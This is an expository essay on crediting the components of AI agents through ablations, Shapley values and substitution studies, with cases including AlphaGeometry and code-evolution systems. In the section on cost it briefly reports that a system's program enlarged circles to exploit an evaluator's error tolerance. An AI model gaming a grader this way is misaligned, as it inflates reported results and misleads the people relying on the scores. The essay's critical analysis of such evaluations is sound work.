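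Suppose an agent scores 20 with neither tools nor retrieval, 50 with tools only, 40 with retrieval only and 60 with both. The two components together raise the score by 40 points. Leave-one-out attributes 60 − 40 = 20 points to tools and 60 − 50 = 10 to retrieval, for a total of 30. Add-alone attributes 50 − 20 = 30 points to tools and 40 − 20 = 20 to retrieval, for a total of 50. Neither total is 40 because the agent can solve some tasks with either component. Leave-one-out credits neither component for those tasks, while add-alone credits both.

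*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering researchers, also describes adding the components to a baseline one at a time. The gains then always sum to 40 points, but the split depends on the order. Tools account for 30 points and retrieval for 10 if tools are added first, but each accounts for 20 if retrieval is added first.

The *Shapley value* is the average over all possible orders, which here gives tools 25 points and retrieval 15. Its formula is

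φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the gain from adding i to the components in S. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly those components come before i.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Shapley (1967) explained in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* that it is the only division that meets a few simple conditions. The credits must add up to the whole gain (efficiency). Two components that have the same effect in every combination must get equal credit (symmetry), and one that never changes the score must get none (the null-player condition, which some versions include in the others). If an evaluator adds the scores of two tests, each component's credit must be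 the sum of its credits on the separate tests (additivity).

These are conditions for a fair division. In *Cooperative Games*, Serrano (2007) therefore describes the Shapley value as a normative answer about what each member ought to receive. The Shapley value adds no information about the agent beyond the scores used to calculate it.

### Components that need each other

Now suppose the agent scores 20 with neither component, 20 with tools only, 20 with retrieval only and 60 with both. This could happen if the retriever finds data files that the agent can use only by running code. Removing either component lowers the score by 40 points, so under leave-one-out the two components get a total credit of 80 points for a combined gain of 40. Under add-alone they get no credit, because neither component raises the score by itself.

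| | Overlapping: tools | Overlapping: retrieval | Total | Needing each other: tools | Needing each other: retrieval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 20 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Add-alone | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 25 | 15 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Shapley used a similar example in which a left or right glove is worthless alone, a pair sells for $1, and the owner of each glove gets 50 cents. In the Pokémon case, where the model and the scaffold each seemed responsible for the whole score, the same arithmetic would give each of them half.

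With two components, the methods differ only in how much of the interaction they count toward each component. The interaction is f(both) − f(tools) − f(retrieval) + f(none), which is −10 in the first example and 40 in the second. Add-alone counts none of it toward each component, leave-one-out counts all of it, and the Shapley value counts half.

Splitting the gain equally is a reasonable convention, but it hides whether the components depend on each other, which a developer needs to know. Consider another agent that scores 20 with neither component, 40 with either one alone and 60 with both. Its Shapley values are also 20 and 20. Dropping retrieval from this agent loses half the gain, while dropping it from the earlier agent, whose components need each other, loses all of it. Any credits that add up to the gain and treat the two components alike will be 20 and 20 for both agents. Leave-one-out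 does distinguish them, giving each component 40 points in the earlier agent and 20 in this one, but the earlier agent's credits then add up to twice its gain. The four scores show the difference directly, so they are worth publishing alongside any credits.

Leave-one-out can also miss a valuable component entirely. If the agent scores 60 with tools, retrieval or both, and 20 with neither, removing just one of them from the full agent leaves the score at 60. Someone who concluded that both were useless and removed them would lower the score by 40 points.

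### Removing one component at a time

Most evaluators report only leave-one-out results. *NoeVera* (2026) describes an agent that combines several kinds of document search with simulated experiments and scores 0.80 out of 1. Removing any one component lowered the score by at most 0.03, while replacing the whole arrangement lowered it by 0.10 to 0.12. The paper concludes that the gains come from components acting together rather than from one mechanism.

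That may be true, but the numbers fit just as well if the components' effects simply add up. Removing the four kinds of search one at a time lowered the score by 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.03, which already totals 0.10. Each score is also uncertain by 0.02 or 0.03. Testing whether the components depend on each other would require removing them in combination.

In *Trace-to-Architecture*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) switched three components of an agent on and off in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. They were a library of notes on how to do the tasks ("skill cards"), a check that blocks bad actions, and a memory of what the agent had seen so far. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the model, the full system scored 85.2. Removing one component lowered the score by between 14.3 and 20.2 points, and the three losses add up to 49.3. Removing all three together lowered it by 47.5.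 The credits for adding each component alone, calculated from the runs with only one component left, add up to 43.1.

So these components contributed almost independently, and the choice of method matters little. The remaining differences could be due to chance, because the evaluators ran each reduced system only once, on 241 tasks.

The researchers also looked at what went wrong after each removal, which a score alone cannot show. Without the skill cards, the number of tasks with a factual error or wrong answer rose from 4 to 28. Without the action check, 16 more tasks ended in a fatal mistake, and in 12 of these the check would have blocked the mistaken action. This is strong evidence that the check helps by blocking fatal actions, as its designers intended.

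Even when every removal lowers the score, the losses may be too uncertain to rank. *YouRA* (2026), which describes an agent for scientific research, reports removing four components one at a time and comparing scores on 30 pairings of a model and a task. All four losses were statistically significant, but they did not differ significantly from one another. A developer can conclude that each component helps but can't tell which to improve first.

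### All 32 combinations of five components

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested every combination of five common components, so the study can compare all the ways of assigning credit. Each component was a short block of text in the prompt:

- Planning told the model to plan its next step before acting.
- Tool use described the commands for searching, looking up a word and submitting an answer.
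- Memory told it to keep track of what it had found.
- Structured reasoning told it to set out its evidence, the gaps and the next step.
- Reflection told it to assess its progress after each result.

The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. The test used 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one article, and 100 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. The model had up to four steps for each. The HotpotQA score measures word overlap with the right answer, from 0 to 1, and the GSM8K score is the fraction correct.

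| Component | Shapley value, HotpotQA | Shapley value, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

On HotpotQA, the 16 combinations with tool use averaged 0.204, and the 16 without it averaged 0.043. Tool use alone scored highest, at 0.284, while the full system scored 0.210.

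Those scores come from a single run of each combination, so Liu repeated some combinations with ten random seeds. Tool use alone averaged 0.233, compared with 0.177 for the full system, and did better with eight of the ten seeds (p = 0.023). Leaving out the seed that first suggested the effect weakens the result slightly, to p = 0.046. The full set of instructions probably made this small model worse.

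The evidence against particular components is weaker. Adding memory to tool use lowered the score by 0.104 in the single run but by only 0.006 over ten seeds. Adding planning or structured reasoning also made no clear difference, while adding reflection lowered the score from 0.233 to 0.193. The Shapley values come only from the single run. The 95% confidence interval for planning's value, −0.055 to −0.003, only just excludes zero, and memory's value is not significant.

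On GSM8K, the best combination was tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, which got 43% correct, compared with 24% for the full system and 22% for tool use alone. The true gap between the best combination and the full system is probably smaller than 19 points, because Liu picked the winner after seeing all the scores. There are 31 combinations smaller than the full system, and the highest of 31 noisy scores will usually beat one noisy score even if the components do nothing. It was therefore almost inevitable that some smaller combination would match or beat the full system in every setting. The ten-seed comparison on HotpotQA is much better evidence because it retests one specific combination.

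Liu also warns developers against adding components one at a time and stopping when no addition helps, claiming that on GSM8K this method would stop at tool use alone. But the paper's table lists tool use with reflection at 33%, 11 points higher than tool use alone. A developer following this method would therefore add reflection, then structured reasoning, and reach the best combination.

#### Larger models

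Extra components did less harm with better models. For Llama-3.1-70B on HotpotQA, tool use alone scored 0.369 and the full system 0.372. Adding reflection to tool use had lowered the 8B model's score by 0.072 in the single run, but it raised the 70B model's score by the same amount, to 0.441. This was the 70B model's best score, though not significantly higher than the full system's.

The differences vanished with Claude Haiku 4.5, where all eight combinations that Liu tested scored between 0.395 and 0.398. A capable model probably plans and tracks its findings without being told to. The paper also reports that memory lowered one of Haiku's scores by 5%, which cannot be right if all the scores lie in that range.

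Haiku's performance does depend on its scaffold in some settings. On GAIA, its score differed by 26 points between two of Starace's scaffolds with identical tools. Planning and memory are of little use on questions with a limit of four steps, and Liu acknowledges that both might matter more on longer tasks.

#### Do the components interact?

The paper's results seem to conflict on how much interactions between components matter. A regression that adds up a fixed effect for each component explains 91.6% of the variation in the 32 HotpotQA scores, which suggests that interactions hardly matter. But Liu also reports many *sign reversals*, where a component hurts in one combination and helps in another. For example, structured reasoning lowered the score by about 0.07 when added to tool use alone, and raised it by 0.094 when planning and reflection were also present.

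The good fit is mostly due to tool use. Based on a calculation from Liu's table, tool use alone explains about 86% of the variation in the 32 scores. The other four components add less than 6 percentage points, and about 8% remains unexplained. So a model can fit the scores very well and still be wrong about how those four components combine.

The sign reversals are weak evidence too. None of the 20 largest reversals is significant after correcting for the 325 comparisons Liu made. The combination of tool use, planning, structured reasoning and reflection, whose score of 0.254 produced the reversal above, averaged 0.170 over ten seeds, the lowest of the eleven averages in the paper. So the data are compatible with strong interactions among the four minor components and also with none. More questions and more seeds would settle whether these interactions exist.

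#### What the tool-use credit includes

Tool use may have been given too much credit. Liu points out that the text block describing the search commands also describes the command for submitting an answer. A model without the block had therefore not been told how to finish. On GSM8K the five Shapley values sum to 0.240, the full system's score, so by the efficiency condition the bare model must have scored zero. A language model of this size can surely solve some grade-school maths problems, so at least part of the credit given to tool use belongs to the submission command. The experiment could have separated the two effects by including that command in every combination.

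Liu controlled for prompt length by replacing real components with meaningless padding of the same length. In the two-component version, the score fell from 0.198 to 0.031, which shows that the text of the components matters. But 0.031 is typical of prompts without the tool-use block, so the padding had apparently replaced that block too. The result therefore doesn't rule out that extra length is what harms the full system. Adding padding to a prompt that keeps the tool-use block would test that.

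### Estimating credit from fewer runs

To calculate exact Shapley values for n components, an evaluator has to run the agent on the whole test with each of the 2ⁿ combinations. That is 32 runs for five components, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. The usual shortcut is to add the components in a random order, record the gain from each, and repeat with new random orders. Each component's average gain approaches its Shapley value as the number of orders grows.

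*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) used sampling to measure how much each tool contributed to an agent's response to one prompt. The method first runs the agent with each tool removed in turn, then with a random selection of the other tool combinations. With eight tools and half the combinations sampled, this takes about 130 runs instead of 256. If the fraction sampled stays at half, the number of runs still doubles with every new tool, so an agent with twenty tools would need a much smaller fraction.

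The tests used GPT-4o-mini and tools such as a calculator, stock prices and Wikipedia. Scores from repeated runs were very similar (a cosine similarity of 0.945, where 1 means identical proportions). In another test, Horovicz added four irrelevant tools, such as an alarm and a music player. The tool that the prompt called for scored 0.53 on average, compared with 0.07 for the irrelevant ones, and ranked first for six of seven prompts.

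These were easy cases, since each prompt had one obviously suitable tool. Horovicz also found that removing the top-ranked tool changed the response far more than removing the bottom-ranked one (0.67 versus 0.05). But the ranking was calculated partly from those same removals, which made this result likely.

A more serious limitation is that AgentSHAP's f(S) measures how similar the response is to the full system's response, not whether it is correct. If a faulty stock-price tool leads the agent to a wrong answer, removing the tool changes the answer, so the tool gets a high score. AgentSHAP can therefore help a developer find which tool influenced a response, but it cannot show that the tool made the agent more capable.

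In *SkillShapley*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided credit more finely, among the steps of a "skill", a file of written instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. For three skills with 9, 10 and 11 steps, they ran every combination of steps (512, 1,024 and 2,048 respectively), which gave them exact values to check their estimates against.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues use a sampling method in which one run can serve in several comparisons. It starts with the empty file, the full file, each step alone and each file with one step missing. It then picks combinations that differ by a single step from many of those already tested, concentrating on cases where a step's effect varies most or has been measured few times. In a trial with a ten-step skill, 99 combinations gave 206 usable comparisons, compared with 115 distinct ones from random orders. With budgets of 243 to 363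 combinations, the method came closer to the exact values than the other estimators they tried. It is biased because it samples some comparisons more than others, and they recommend it for ranking steps rather than for precise values.

Leave-one-out and add-alone credits gave many steps the same score, while the exact Shapley values distinguished them. The valuable steps tended to tell the agent what to do in a particular situation. In a factory-scheduling skill, one of the best steps (+0.116) was code for deciding when to move a job to another machine. A sentence in a document-editing skill that only explained the cause of a Word formatting problem scored −0.019.

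Values this precise can mislead, because each combination ran on only three test cases. Each combination's success rate could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which is one reason for all the ties. Averaging over hundreds of combinations reduces random error, but a step that happens not to matter in those three cases will look useless however many combinations the evaluator runs.

Another way to save runs is to choose the combinations in advance. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, running DeepSeek V4 Flash, to write input files for GEOS, a program that simulates underground rock and fluids. They had four components to add to the agent: document retrieval, a sheet of notes, a file checker that the agent could call, and an automatic check before it finished. Of the 16 possible combinations, they ran the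 eight with an even number of components: none, each of the six pairs, and all four. Each component is on in four of these and off in the other four, and every other component is on equally often in both groups. Comparing the average results of the two groups gives the component's effect without mixing in interactions between pairs.

Retrieval lowered the average score on the validation tasks from 0.917 to 0.880, and the other components changed it by at most 0.011. The design makes some interactions impossible to tell apart. For example, an interaction between retrieval and the notes would look the same as one between the two checks. Those checks also use the same validation program, so their separate effects are hard to interpret.

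The result for retrieval did not carry over to other software. With LAMMPS, a program for simulating molecules, Ho and colleagues found that retrieval and the notes accounted for the improvement. An ablation measures a component's effect on one benchmark, and a component that hurts there can help on another.

### Choosing what counts as "off" and what counts as a component

Some components can't be switched off in a useful test. An agent with no way to choose actions does nothing, so its score would be uninformative. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) substituted components instead. They divided an agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules, started with the weak model Llama 3 8B in all four, and tested all 16 combinations of keeping it or replacing it with a stronger model.

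Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every module raised the success rate on maths problems from 18% to 83%. The action module accounted for 44 of those 65 points and the reasoning module for 13. On operating-system tasks, reasoning accounted for 46 of 60 points and action for only 7. These contributions are measured relative to the weak default model and would change with a different default. When Yang and colleagues repeated one task with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the default, 92% of the pairs of tested models kept the same order on the reasoning module, but only 58% did on the reflection module, where chance would give 50%.

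Removing a component can also put the model in conditions it wasn't tuned for. The remaining prompt may mention a tool that no longer exists, or the developer may have adjusted everything else to suit the missing component. A model trained with the component may also have learned to rely on it. The drop in score then reflects both the loss of the component and the mismatch it leaves behind. A fairer comparison would give the reduced system the same amount of elicitation as the full one, but each ablation then takes much more work.

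In the ScienceWorld experiment, the system without its three components scored 37.7, close to the 36.2 of the simple prompt that development had started from, so removing them seems to have done little damage beyond taking away what they had added. But Wang and colleagues removed only parts that could be disabled independently, and left the agent's operating rules in place because removing them would have disrupted normal execution. Liu, Zhang and colleagues note a similar problem with instructions in which each step depends on the one before. If removing one step makes all the later ones fail, that step's high value may show only that the sequence needs it, not that it is especially well designed.

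The credits also depend on how the evaluator divides the system into components. The agent in the earlier example scores 60 with tools and retrieval together and 20 otherwise, so each has a Shapley value of 20. If the developer adds a second, identical retriever, the agent performs as before, but tools get 26.7 points and each retriever gets 6.7, so retrieval's total falls from 20 to 13.3. The credit is split as in the glove game with two right gloves and one left, where the owner of the only left glove gets two thirds of the dollar.

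Splitting a component can have the opposite effect. If the evaluator counts the tools as two components, say a code editor and a program runner, and the agent needs both of them as well as the retriever, each of the three gets 13.3 points. The tools' total rises from 20 to 26.7, even though the agent hasn't changed. A developer could make a favourite component look more important by listing its essential parts separately, so evaluators should choose the list of components before they see the scores.

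## Replacing the credited component with something simpler

When an evaluator removes a component, the score may fall only because the system needs something in that position. The evaluator can check this with a *substitution*, which replaces the component with a different one and leaves the rest of the system unchanged, much as a drug trial compares a drug with a placebo. If a random or rule-based replacement does as well as the original, the system did not need the original to get that score.

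Suppose an agent scores 60 with a trained planner, 20 without a planner, and 55 with a planner that picks each step at random from a list. An ablation would credit the trained planner with 40 points. Substituting the random planner shows that 35 of those points come from having any steps to follow, and only 5 from the training.

The original component can still be useful when a simpler replacement works well, since this agent would lose 40 points with no planner. The original may also be cheaper, or better at harder tasks that the test left out. When a replacement does badly, the evaluator learns even less, because somebody may later build a better one. All of these issues came up with AlphaGeometry, a theorem prover whose language model got much of the credit until programs without one matched its performance.

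### How AlphaGeometry works

AlphaGeometry is a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems in plane geometry. Its symbolic engine starts from the facts stated in a problem and applies fixed rules of deduction until it proves the theorem or can find nothing new. It also writes equal angles, lengths and ratios as linear equations and solves them to get further equalities. But the engine can only make deductions about points already in the diagram, and many olympiad proofs depend on adding a new point.

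A language model proposes the new points. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe training it on 100 million theorems and proofs that the engine had generated from random diagrams. To prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, the two parts take turns:

1. The engine deduces what it can from AB = AC and gets stuck.
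2. The language model reads the problem and proposes a construction: let D be the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine runs again. It now has two triangles with matching sides, ABD and ACD, so the angles at B and C are equal.
4. If the engine were still stuck, the language model would propose another point. On hard problems the system follows up to 512 lines of proposals at once.

The engine checks every deduction, so the language model never has to write a correct proof, and a bad suggestion only wastes time. Random suggestions are therefore a plausible replacement for the model's, since a few may be useful if the engine can try enough of them.

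### Thirty olympiad problems

The test was a set of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students. The engine alone solved 14 and the full system solved 25, close to the average gold medallist's 25.9. The language model therefore gets credit for 11 problems under ablation.

Trinh and colleagues also tried replacing the trained language model. When GPT-4 proposed the points, the system solved 15 problems. With a fixed set of human-written rules for adding points, it solved 18, even though they gave this version 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half to match AlphaGeometry's computing power. The system therefore solved 7 more problems with the trained language model than with the rules.

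*Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) tests a method that adds no points. Wu's method, which the mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published in 1978, turns a problem into polynomial equations in the points' coordinates and checks by algebra whether the conclusion follows. Trinh and colleagues had reported that it solved 10 of the 30 problems. When Sinha and colleagues translated the problems by hand and reran the method, it solved 15, even though their software could not express 4 of the 30. A laptop solved 14 of the 15 in less than five seconds each.

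They then ran Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's engine and counted a problem as solved if either succeeded. Together they solved 21 problems, as many as AlphaGeometry did when its language model hadn't been through the main stage of training. Wu's method and the full AlphaGeometry together solved 27. These totals imply that Wu's method solves 5 of the 11 problems that the language model had added. Those 5 did not need a language model, though Wu's method doesn't produce a proof that people can easily read. The other 6 were still solved only with a language model.

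In December 2025, Duan, Liang and colleagues made a closer substitution in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. They kept AlphaGeometry's general design but replaced the language model with a random choice of constructions. Their system solved 25 of the 30 problems. They also found that one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs assumes without justification that three points lie on a line, so they counted AlphaGeometry's score as 24.

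Their own method, HAGeo, chooses points more carefully. It calculates the coordinates of possible new points and looks for coincidences, such as a midpoint that happens to fall on a circle through three other points. It then adds several of these points, chosen at random, and runs the engine again. HAGeo solved 28 problems without a neural network.

The comparison is less clean than it looks, because Duan and colleagues also rebuilt the engine:

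| What adds the points | Problems solved with AlphaGeometry's engine | Problems solved with HAGeo's engine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 15 |
| Fixed human-written rules | 18 | – |
| AlphaGeometry's language model | 24 | – |
| Random choice | – | 25 |
| HAGeo's rules | – | 28 |

Only the first row has results for both engines. On its own, the new engine solves just one more problem than the old one, so it isn't much stronger at deduction. But it is far faster, averaging 1.75 seconds against 42.77, and speed matters a lot to a method that relies on thousands of guesses. With the old engine, the method might not have tried enough random points to solve 25 problems, and AlphaGeometry's language model might have solved more than 24 with the new one.

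Some evidence suggests that the language model's proposals are better than random ones. Trinh and colleagues found that AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems when it followed 8 lines of proposals instead of 512. So I think a system can get AlphaGeometry's score on this benchmark without a language model, but I wouldn't conclude that random points are as good as the language model's.

The table also shows how much the conclusion depends on the quality of the stand-in. The language model looked hard to replace when the stand-in was the set of rules that Trinh and colleagues used. Duan and colleagues argue that those rules were too rigid. For example, one rule always added a particular midpoint whenever two others were present. HAGeo's rules also come from people who know geometry, but they adapt to the diagram.

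### Harder problems

Another objection is that the 30 problems are too easy to separate good methods from bad ones. Users of a mathematics app had rated the difficulty of olympiad problems from 1 to 7, and on this scale the 30 problems average 2.85. Duan and colleagues therefore built a larger benchmark, HAGeo-409, with an average difficulty of 3.47. They gave random choice and HAGeo 2,048 attempts per problem, which required roughly as many engine runs as AlphaGeometry's search.

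| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
| 5 to 7 | 65 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

On the 136 problems rated 4 or above, the language model did no better than random choice. AlphaGeometry and random choice each solved 15, while HAGeo solved 35. With four times as many attempts, random choice solved 21 and HAGeo 45. Choosing points well clearly matters on hard problems, since HAGeo solved more with 2,048 attempts than random choice did with 8,192.

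AlphaGeometry was at a disadvantage here, though. To fit the time limit, Duan and colleagues had it follow only 16 lines of proposals, rather than 512. They also stopped each engine run after 60 seconds, which is not much longer than the old engine's average on the easier benchmark, so the engine may have run out of time on some useful proposals. I suspect the language model's proposals are better than these results suggest. Running the model with HAGeo's engine would test this.

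*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to that test. It describes a system with a new engine and language models based on Google's Gemini. The engine is more than 300 times faster than the original and, like HAGeo's, solves 15 of the 30 problems alone. From that same starting point of 15, random choice reaches 25, HAGeo's rules 28 and the language models all 30. That order suggests that the language models choose the best points, but AlphaGeometry2 also had specialised chips and several searches sharing their results, so it may have done better because it tried more points.

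AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of the 50 problems in a larger set that covers all IMO geometry from 2000 to 2024. The engine alone solves 16 of the 42, and the other 26 need new points. When Chervonyi and colleagues used only a language model's most likely output, with no further search, the system solved 2 of the 26. With 32 varied samples it solved 9, and the rest needed the full search. Much of the system's success therefore comes from trying many proposals and using the engine to reject the bad ones.

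### Could the language model replace the engine?

The substitution can also go the other way, with the language model replacing the engine. Without further tuning, Chervonyi and colleagues' language models could not produce a complete proof of an IMO problem, though most of the steps the models wrote were valid. The researchers conclude that the models are "quite capable" of generating full proofs, but this evidence is too weak to support that, because a proof is valid only if every step is. If each step had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a 50-step proof would be right about once in 200 attempts.

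Language models have improved a great deal since then. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a large language model from the Chinese company RedNote got full marks at the 2026 IMO, which included a geometry problem. The best AI score in 2025 was 35 out of 42. The symbolic engine may now be the unnecessary component for olympiad geometry.

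Systems that combine the two have also improved. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes InternGeometry, an agent that tests its ideas in a symbolic engine and solves 44 of the 50 problems. Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MechGeo*, produced proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, for 43 past IMO problems and one from 2026.

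MechGeo's prover can call standard computer algebra software. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as its language model, it proved 73 of 231 statements with the software and 29 without it. With GPT-5.6-Sol instead, it proved 175. Shen and colleagues did not test GPT-5.6-Sol without the software, so it is unclear whether a stronger model needs the software as much.

### Searching for programs with a language model

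AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses language models to improve computer programs, and it has found better solutions to a number of mathematical problems. In one of them, the task is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. A system of this kind works roughly as follows:

1. A person writes a prompt and an evaluator, which is a program that checks and scores any proposed packing. The person often supplies a starting program too.
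2. The language model writes a new program, or changes an old one, to produce a better packing.
3. The evaluator runs the program and stores it with its score.
4. The system selects some earlier programs to show the language model next, usually aiming for both high scores and variety.

The name suggests that the last step, evolution, makes the system work. Gideoni, Risi and Gal tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (first released in February 2026) by replacing the evolution step with something much simpler. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system from Sakana AI. Risi works for the company and Gideoni did part of the research as an intern there, so they had no obvious reason to make ShinkaEvolve look bad.

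The simpler baseline sends the same request to the language model repeatedly and keeps the best program. The other, *sequential conditioned sampling*, asks for 20 programs, then asks for 20 more while showing the model three of the earlier ones, and continues for ten rounds before starting over. It chooses those three at random from the programs that ran without errors, regardless of score.

#### Nine problems at $20 each

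Gideoni and colleagues ran each method on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, spending $20 per problem. All the methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, with as little expert advice as possible. Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, tied on two and did worse on three. Repeated requests matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems.

ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time. One run is not very reliable, since ShinkaEvolve reached the best known result in only one of three runs on circle packing with the plain prompt. The results support the title's claim that the baselines are competitive, but they can't show which method is better.

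A tie or a win can also hide that both methods did badly. One of the nine problems is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. Sequential sampling found 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, so this counts as a win for sampling. AlphaEvolve found 593, and mathematicians already knew of an arrangement with 592.

A stricter test is whether a method beats the best result known before AlphaEvolve. By my count from the published figures, AlphaEvolve did so on all nine problems, ShinkaEvolve and sequential sampling on four each, and repeated requests on two. On one problem, the second autocorrelation inequality, ShinkaEvolve beat the old record and neither baseline did, so the elaborate search may have helped there, though this was again a single run.

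AlphaEvolve's advantage could come from a better search, a larger budget or more expert knowledge. *EvoX* (2026) notes that the number of iterations AlphaEvolve used is not public, so nobody outside Google can easily separate these explanations. However, Gideoni and colleagues cite a later study by George Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs, with budgets of hundreds of dollars.

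The baselines did well on other tasks too. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system designed for machine-learning competitions, in 6 of 10 competitions. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on 8 of 10 problems that call for a good approximate algorithm.

All the search methods initially produced agent scaffolds that did worse on competition maths questions than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The methods had picked scaffolds that scored well by chance on a small validation set. The best of Liu's 31 smaller combinations was likely to look better than it was for a similar reason. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the most promising scaffolds before choosing one, the scaffold found by repeated requests did about as well as a vote over ten answers.

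#### What the simple baselines still contain

"Random" means something different here than in geometry. Duan and colleagues picked constructions by chance, without a language model, while Gideoni and colleagues drew random samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes good code. Gideoni and colleagues' substitution therefore takes credit away from the search procedure but leaves it with the language model, the software libraries it can call, and the people who set up the problem.

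The software libraries can account for much of the score. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) describes runs on the circle-packing problem, where a score of 1 matches AlphaEvolve's result. In one run, the score rose from 0.56 to 0.84 in a single step when the language model first wrote a program that called an optimiser from SciPy, a standard Python library. In another, the model spent 437 generations arranging circles by hand-written formulas and got stuck at 0.82. Every run that ended above 0.99 used SciPy.

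Conventional optimisation software can also find good solutions without a language model. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, wrote several packing problems as equations and inequalities and gave them to general-purpose solvers. In this and earlier work, they improved on some of AlphaEvolve's results. Two of the researchers work for the company that sells one of the solvers, but the group published its solutions, so anyone can check them.

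A more elaborate search can be worthwhile if it saves money. *FrugalEvo* (2026) reports the highest average cost-efficiency on all five mathematical tasks, with three runs of each. With GPT-5.6 models, it found a circle packing with a total radius of 2.635996 for $1.68, slightly above ShinkaEvolve's 2.63598 and AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. I would put little weight on the last digits, because FrugalEvo's program enlarged the circles slightly to exploit the evaluator's error tolerance.

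### Hints in the prompt

The default ShinkaEvolve prompt for circle packing contains a good deal of advice. It includes the best known total, 2.635, and notes that the circles should probably vary in size, with larger ones in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and that a purely hexagonal arrangement may not be the best. It also suggests SciPy's optimisers, including SLSQP, the method that produced the jump from 0.56 to 0.84 in the other experiment.

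Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with a plain one, keeping the starting program and all settings the same. It found the best known packing in all three runs with the expert prompt and in one of three with the plain one. Six runs are too few to measure the effect of the hints. Even if the hints did nothing, four successes in six runs would include all three expert-prompt runs one time in five. But such specific advice probably made a difference, especially the advice to use SciPy.

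Even the plain prompt is not free of hints, since it tells the language model that it is an expert in numerical optimisation.

Giving every method the same prompt does not necessarily make the comparison fair. When Gideoni and colleagues gave the baselines ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt, both scored lower than with the plain one. Sequential sampling fell from 2.6359 to 2.621, and repeated requests from 2.632 to 2.626. They speculate that someone wrote the prompt after watching ShinkaEvolve fail, and added advice against its particular mistakes. Such a prompt would favor ShinkaEvolve over the baselines.

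A different kind of help did work for the simplest baseline. In an earlier version of the study, Gideoni and colleagues gave it a function that calculates the largest possible radii for any set of circle centres. With 1,000 requests, the baseline then found the same packing as ShinkaEvolve. The function already solved part of the problem, so the language model only had to place the centres.

Human help of this kind is easy to overlook in reports of cost. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a system that consists of a single Python script, and its title reports ten new records for $28. The script starts from a ready-made solver that already tries many starting positions and calculates the best radii for each, and the $28 does not include the work of developing those techniques. The result is still good evidence that a complicated search is unnecessary, but the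 language model was improving a program that already worked well.

### Human choices in setting up the problem

A person also decides what kinds of answer the system may look for. The clearest example in Gideoni and colleagues' study is the *uncertainty inequality*, which concerns how soon a function and its Fourier transform (a description of the function by frequency) can both stop being negative. Any suitable function gives an upper bound on a constant, and the aim is to make this bound as small as possible.

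Mathematicians had built such functions as weighted sums of four polynomials from a standard family and reached a bound of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve looked for better weights for the same four polynomials and reached 0.3521, as did ShinkaEvolve and both baselines.

Gideoni and colleagues then changed the problem's formulation instead of the search, rescaling the polynomials to avoid numerical errors and allowing eight of them rather than four. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times the improvement any search had made with the old one.

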